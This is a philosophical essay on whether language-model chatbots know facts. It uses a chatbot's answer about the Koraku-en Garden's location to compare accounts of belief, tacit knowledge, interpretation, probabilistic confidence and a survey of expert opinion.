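In 2026 the philosopher L. A. Paul discussed a chatbot that correctly says the Koraku-en Garden is in Okayama, Japan. Many people would readily say that the chatbot knows where the garden is. Paul still requires knowledge to be true but relaxes what counts as believing. She defines "instrumental" belief, which a machine can have without representing the world as people do, and a corresponding kind of knowledge.

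The chatbot's English sentence is certainly true. Whether anything inside the chatbot is also true depends on how much "without representing the world as people do" rules out. Othello-GPT's internal state for the square E6 can be false, even though it is nothing like a player's picture of the board. If an instrumental belief involves a state of that sort, the truth requirement applies to the machine. If an instrumental belief requires only a reliable habit of printing sentences that serve the user's purposes, the truth requirement may apply only to the sentences.

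A kiosk at Okayama station that printed the garden's location when someone pressed a button would have such a habit. Like the program that printed sentences from an encyclopaedia, it would have no state that was right or wrong about the garden.

A chatbot can answer questions about the garden that nobody anticipated, and in several languages. Jack Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku produces its answers. Goldstein and Levinstein report that in this study the same core features became active for a concept in English, French and Chinese, and separate circuits handled only the final translation. If answers about the garden work this way, questions in English and Chinese would produce different sentences from much the same internal state. That state would be a better candidate than either sentence for what the machine itself gets right. However, a shared feature for the garden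 and another for the city are not enough to form a state that represents the garden as being in the city.

A chatbot can also produce a true sentence from a confused state. Tokyo has a garden called Koishikawa Korakuen. Suppose a chatbot has merged it with the Koraku-en Garden in Okayama, so that it describes the Tokyo garden's ponds and gives its opening hours, but says the garden is in Okayama. The sentence "The Koraku-en Garden is in Okayama" is still true in English, because people use that name for the garden in Okayama, but it is doubtful that the chatbot has a true belief about that garden. So we cannot determine what Paul's chatbot knows from the truth of the sentence alone.

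### One cause behind many answers

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, looks for knowledge in the way a model produces its answers. She takes the idea of tacit knowledge from Martin Davies, who in 1990 placed it between explicit knowledge of a rule and mere conformity to it. A program has explicit knowledge if it answers by looking up a stored statement, such as "Paris is the capital of France". A system merely conforms to a rule if its behaviour fits the rule, whatever goes on inside. Tacit knowledge requires an internal structure that guides the behaviour, though nobody could simply read the rule off it. Davies set three conditions for tacit knowledge.

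1. The system's inputs and outputs have meanings.
2. When several inputs and outputs share a pattern of meaning, a single cause inside the system accounts for all of them.
3. The inputs share some property that leads the system to process them in the same way.

The second condition is the main one. Two networks might both answer "Okayama" to the prompts "Koraku-en is in the city of", "To visit Koraku-en, take a train to" and "Koraku-en's nearest main station is". One might have memorised three separate continuations, while the other relies on a common cause for all three. Their answers to these prompts can't distinguish them, but an intervention can. Changing the common cause should change all three answers, while changing one memorised link should change only one.

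Davies thought neural networks would fail the third condition. The word "coffee" produces somewhat different activations in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the inputs share no exact property. Budding replies that a language model only needs to give similar inputs nearby vectors, since this can lead to similar processing. Her main evidence that models meet the second condition comes from ROME, the method for overwriting single facts. Editing one statement also changed the model's answers to paraphrases of it. She calls this evidence preliminary. In other tests, an edited fact often failed to affect practical tasks or questions asked in the opposite direction, which suggests that the common cause affects only a limited range of outputs.

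None of the three conditions requires truth. If researchers edited a model so that it placed Koraku-en in Tokyo, and the change spread to all three prompts, the model would meet the conditions as well as before. We would have to add a truth requirement to call the result knowledge. The conditions give meanings to the inputs and outputs, but Budding, like Davies, does not require the common cause to have a meaning of its own. A system could therefore have tacit knowledge in this sense even if its sentences were the only things in it with truth-conditions.

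Budding leaves open whether tacit knowledge counts as knowledge in any stronger sense. She mentions the objection that a speaker can follow a rule of grammar without having the concepts needed to state it, and that such states operate only in special circumstances, such as forming sentences, while a belief can be used for many purposes. If the three answers about the garden had a common cause, that would be good evidence of a state worth examining, but we would still need a theory of content to say that the state represents the garden as being in Okayama.

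### A truth-condition without a settled role

Goldstein and Levinstein hypothesize that a language model's activations refer to things in the world and have truth-conditions. They argue that these activations satisfy the leading theories of representation, including those that require a state to carry information, affect the output, share the structure of what it represents, or result from selection.

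Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that linear probes could recover the locations of cities and landmarks from the activations of Llama-2 models, which had learned only from text. The results held across different prompts. A model might have a state that places Koraku-en on something like a map, but that state need not have the same truth-condition as the chatbot's sentence that the garden is in Okayama. If the state placed the garden a hundred kilometres too far east, it would be roughly right about the position and wrong about the city. It could also give the position perfectly without representing where Okayama's boundaries lie. To know that the garden is in Okayama, the model would need to connect the garden's position to the city.

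Fodor and Dretske held that believing something requires an internal state that represents it and plays the right part in the system. On this view, called representationalism, that state is what is true or false. Goldstein and Levinstein think that some of a model's states probably have truth-conditions but leave open whether any of them plays this part. Their main worry is instability, because a small change in a question can produce a very different answer. If the chatbot says "Okayama" to one user and agrees with another who insists on Tokyo, it is unclear which answer expresses a belief.

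They suggest two replies. Each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own beliefs, so one agent believes the garden is in Okayama and another believes it is in Tokyo. Or the model might have a stable aim, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes say what it does not believe. The second reply is easier to test, since researchers could check whether the state that places the garden in Okayama persists while the model agrees with the user about Tokyo. On the first reply, the knower lasts only as long as one conversation. That reply also leaves out the weights that the conversations share, which produced the correct answer.

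The same choice between weights and activations comes up in an argument by Grace Helton. She holds that a believer ought to give up a belief when faced with strong counter-evidence, and that nobody ought to do what they cannot do. It follows that a state that cannot respond to counter-evidence is not a belief. A model's weights stay fixed after training, so they seem not to qualify. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that the activations do change when new evidence appears in a conversation, so a model might have active beliefs even if its weights contain none. A chatbot's knowledge would then be oddly intermittent. It would know where the garden is only while processing a text about it, whereas a resident of Okayama knows this even while asleep.

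### What the state is supposed to achieve

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, consider a quick argument that language models have beliefs because they know many things, and whoever knows something believes it. They reject this argument because people can also learn from a dictionary, or from animal tracks in the snow, and neither the dictionary nor the snow knows anything. They then grant, for the sake of argument, that a model's internal states represent the world, and ask whether any of these states is a belief.

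Their test distinguishes belief from other states by the standard a state must meet to be correct. For belief that standard is truth, so a false belief is defective simply because it is false. Someone who wrongly believes they are the head chef of a French restaurant has made a mistake, even if the belief improves their cooking, while someone who only imagines it has not.

A network trained only to predict text seems to have a different standard. Suppose an old guidebook's error led most of its training text to put Koraku-en in Tokyo. A state that represents the garden as in Tokyo would be false, but it would do everything training required, because it would help the network predict that text. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that such a state would not be a belief, even if it belonged to an elaborate model of the world. Developers can change the standard with further training that rewards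 truthful answers. The same state would then be defective, and a state that put the garden in the right place could be a belief. Hofweber and colleagues also discuss other ways of connecting a model with the truth, including choosing the original training text carefully.

On this account the state can be false both before and after the further training. What changes is whether its falsity counts against it.

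The argument assumes that the purpose of the whole training process sets the standard of correctness for each state. By the same reasoning, natural selection, which favours survival and reproduction, would set the standard for our beliefs. A comforting falsehood would then be correct if it helped someone raise more children. Hofweber and colleagues would have to explain why truth can be the standard for states of a brain, which evolved for something else, but not for states of a network trained to predict text. Further training doesn't fully remove the difficulty, because judges may reward answers for being brief or helpful as well as true.

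### What the best interpretation assigns

Interpretationists think that a system believes whatever the best overall interpretation of it assigns, so looking for a particular inner state is the wrong way to find out what the chatbot believes. Daniel Dennett, Donald Davidson and David Lewis developed different versions of this view. On the version that Goldstein and Levinstein discuss, the interpretation has to explain the system's behaviour, and it assigns beliefs and desires together. In Robert Stalnaker's formulation, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy your desires if that belief and your other beliefs were true.

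Suppose a user in Osaka asks the chatbot to plan a day at Koraku-en. It suggests a westbound train, checks the weather in Okayama and recommends lunch near Okayama Castle. We can explain this by supposing that it wants to help and believes the garden is in Okayama. If we supposed instead that it believes the garden is in Tokyo, we would have to add that it thinks westbound trains from Osaka go to Tokyo, or that it wants the user to get lost. Either addition would lead us to expect behaviour that we don't observe. An interpreter can attribute any belief to the chatbot, but its behaviour makes some attributions much worse than others.

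The chatbot would have the belief if the best interpretation of its behaviour would include it, even if nobody ever carried out that interpretation. Several interpretations may be equally good, but Davidson compared such cases to measuring temperature in Fahrenheit or Celsius, where different numbers record the same facts. Content still depends partly on the standards for judging interpretations, such as simplicity and rationality. If those standards merely reflected what people find convenient, content would be partly observer-relative.

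On this view, the whole system has beliefs that are true or false, and no separate activation has to represent the garden's location. If the chatbot is right about Japanese trains, cities and castles but tells everyone who asks that Koraku-en is in Tokyo, the best interpretation is that it has one false belief. Davidson thought that an interpreter must take most of a speaker's beliefs to be true, since otherwise there is no reason to think that they are about one thing and not another. A chatbot that got nearly everything about Japan wrong would therefore have no clear beliefs about Koraku-en.

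A more troublesome interpretation is that the chatbot wants to write whatever usually appears in such conversations, and believes that people usually write "Okayama". This fits the planned day trip just as well. We couldn't rule it out by showing the chatbot proof that the usual answer is wrong and seeing it change its answer. The chatbot might care about the garden, but a system that imitated written conversations would also change its answer, because people in them often accept corrections.

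Systems that act over many steps give interpreters more behaviour to explain. Goldstein and Levinstein describe programs built on language models that make a plan, write code, run tests and change the plan when a test fails. A similar travel program might book a ticket, find that the station has no bus to the garden and look for another route. Beliefs about the garden and a goal of getting someone there would be a natural explanation, but Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether such programs have beliefs and goals. This is because the user sets the program's goals, a new session usually starts with no memory of the last, and the program's behaviour may result from a mix of influences with no clear order of priority.

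### A log of a machine's thoughts

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes that researchers try to identify a system's propositional attitudes, such as its beliefs, desires and degrees of confidence. Finding active concepts is not enough, because features for "Koraku-en" and "Okayama" might both be active whether the model represents the garden as being in Okayama or as not being there. Even after identifying the whole proposition, researchers would still need to determine whether the model is judging it true, supposing it for the sake of argument, or aiming to make a user believe it. Chalmers's long-term goal is "thought logging", which means recording a system's most relevant attitudes over time. For the chatbot, the log might contain a judgement that Koraku-en is in Okayama, a degree of confidence, and the goal of answering the user.

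To produce such a log, researchers need a theory that connects attitudes to what they can measure. A probe cannot supply one, because the researchers choose its labels. Chalmers turns to radical interpretation, which Davidson named in 1973. In Lewis's version, an interpreter knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out his beliefs, desires and meanings. Davidson's interpreter has only Karl's behaviour. Suppose two chatbots behaved identically in every circumstance, but one relied on a common cause for its answers about the garden and the other on an enormous table of memorised answers. Davidson's method would have to give both the same log, while Lewis's could give them different ones.

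Chalmers hopes to avoid some disputes about minds by using "generalized" attitudes, which need not be beliefs in the ordinary sense. He thinks that even a thermostat plausibly represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has the goal that it be 70. This makes the project easier to start, but we learn little about whether a chatbot believes anything by finding that it has an attitude a thermostat can also have. Calling the thermostat's state a generalized attitude also doesn't settle whether that state is about the room or the air at the sensor.

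### Ninety per cent sure

Many systems work with probabilities. A chatbot might be 90 per cent confident that Koraku-en is in Okayama. The garden is there, so this is better than being 60 per cent confident. A common scoring rule for forecasts penalises the first by (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 and the second by (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. But neither degree of confidence is true or false, so it is not obvious how either could be knowledge.

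The probability that a model gives to a word may not be its confidence in a claim. Suppose it continues "The Koraku-en Garden is in" with "Okayama" at 0.60, "Japan" at 0.35 and "Tokyo" at 0.05. "Japan" is also correct, so it does not compete with "Okayama". If we compare only the two cities, Okayama gets 0.60/0.65, or about 0.92. Hofweber and colleagues propose an account that derives a model's strength of belief from its next-token probabilities alone. Any such account has to allow for the many ways a model can express the same claim and the different levels of detail at which it can answer a question correctly.

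Some networks also encode probabilities. Goldstein and Levinstein describe work by Adam Shai and colleagues, who trained networks only on output sequences from processes with hidden states. The networks' activations encoded how likely each hidden state was, in the geometric arrangement that probability theory predicts. Such an encoding can be correct or incorrect by the standards of probability theory, but even a correct one can assign most of the probability to the wrong hidden state when the evidence is misleading.

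One way to find a state that can be true or false is to ask what the system believes outright. The simplest rule is that it believes anything to which it assigns a probability above some threshold. But suppose a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and one winner, so each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing. With a threshold of 0.99, someone would believe of every ticket that it will lose, while being certain that one will win. Most philosophers also deny that the holder of a losing ticket knows before the draw that it will lose, even though that belief would be true and extremely probable.

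A better proposal is that believing something outright means treating it as settled in reasoning and action. A chatbot that plans the whole trip around Okayama treats the garden's location as settled, but one that adds an alternative plan in case the garden is in Tokyo does not, even if both give Okayama the same probability. The outright belief is true or false, so it can meet the truth requirement for knowledge, unlike the probability behind it. A chatbot's habit of advising users to check details makes it harder to tell what it treats as settled, because developers may have trained it to give that advice about everything.

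Sarah Moss argued in a 2018 book that degrees of confidence can themselves be knowledge. Someone who has examined a coin can know that it is as likely to land heads as tails, without having any outright belief about how it will land. On Moss's view, the content of such a state is a set of probability assignments instead of a set of ways the world might be. The truth requirement then applies to the probabilistic content, so if a forecaster knows that it will probably rain, then it will probably rain. A chatbot could therefore know that Koraku-en is probably in Okayama. However, "it is probably in Okayama" does not describe the garden's location in the way that "it is in Okayama" does. Anyone who thinks that a truth-condition must be a condition on the world will say that Moss has changed the requirement, and that the chatbot cannot know where the garden is until it believes that the garden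 is in Okayama, not just that it probably is.

### Five definitions and a survey

In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) adapted five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models. They asked philosophers and computer scientists to rate their agreement with each definition from 1 to 5. In the table below, 4 and 5 count as agreeing, and 1 and 2 as disagreeing.

| Knowledge is | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
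|---|---|---|
| true belief that fits with everything else the subject believes | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| justified true belief | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| a basic state that cannot be analysed into others | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| true belief that results from intellectual virtue | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| belief that helps its owner make correct predictions | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

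A model can know something by one definition and not by another. Fierro and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B about the platypus, and it said that platypuses are mammals, that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do lay eggs. They concluded that it did not know that platypuses are mammals by the first definition, because its other beliefs implied the opposite. They concluded that it did know this by the second, because it could explain the classification step by step, and by the last, because most of what it inferred was correct.

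The first verdict seems too strict. "Mammals do not lay eggs" can be a rough generalisation, like "birds fly", and someone who accepts it can consistently make an exception for the platypus. The definition also requires a subject to believe everything that follows from what it believes. No one does this, so by this standard people would not know where Koraku-en is either.

The virtue definition was popular in both groups, but it is hard to apply to a chatbot. Fierro and colleagues require that only truthfulness motivate the belief. Training that also rewards brevity and helpfulness seems to violate this requirement, and it is unclear what it would mean for a model to have a motive. They suggest checking whether the model relied on sources it represents as reliable.

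The heavy vote against treating knowledge as a basic state should not count against Williamson, whom they cite for that definition. They translate his view as the claim that a model knows whatever is in its "knowledge bank", and in the appendix they drop the axiom that what is known is true, which Williamson accepts. The second definition also poorly reflects the views of Robert Nozick, whom they cite for it. He is best known for replacing justification with the requirement that a belief track the truth.

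Fierro and colleagues also asked whether language models know anything. Of the philosophers, 11 per cent said that models already do and 54 per cent said that they don't. The computer scientists were almost evenly split, with 34 per cent saying yes and 31 per cent no. Asked whether models could know things in theory, 24 per cent of philosophers said yes and 33 per cent said no, compared with 55 and 21 per cent of computer scientists. Only 22 per cent of philosophers and 7 per cent of computer scientists denied that non-human entities can know things, but the question was deliberately vague, and some respondents may have been thinking of animals rather than machines.

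The survey had 105 respondents, about 53 of them philosophers and 38 computer scientists. Among the computer scientists, "yes" beat "no" by about one person. Fierro and colleagues recruited volunteers through mailing lists and their own contacts, and these volunteers may not be typical of either profession. The researchers suspect that the word "useful" in the question about predictions put some people off, and they did not tell respondents how much the first definition demands. The answers date from 2024, and experience with newer models may have changed some minds since.

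Respondents who disagreed about whether models know things may have agreed about everything that happens inside the models. A philosopher who answered "no" might have thought that a model's states cannot be false, that they can be false but are not beliefs, or that they are beliefs without justification. Asking separately about the garden's location, the internal state behind the model's answer, and how the model uses that state would show where the two professions disagree.
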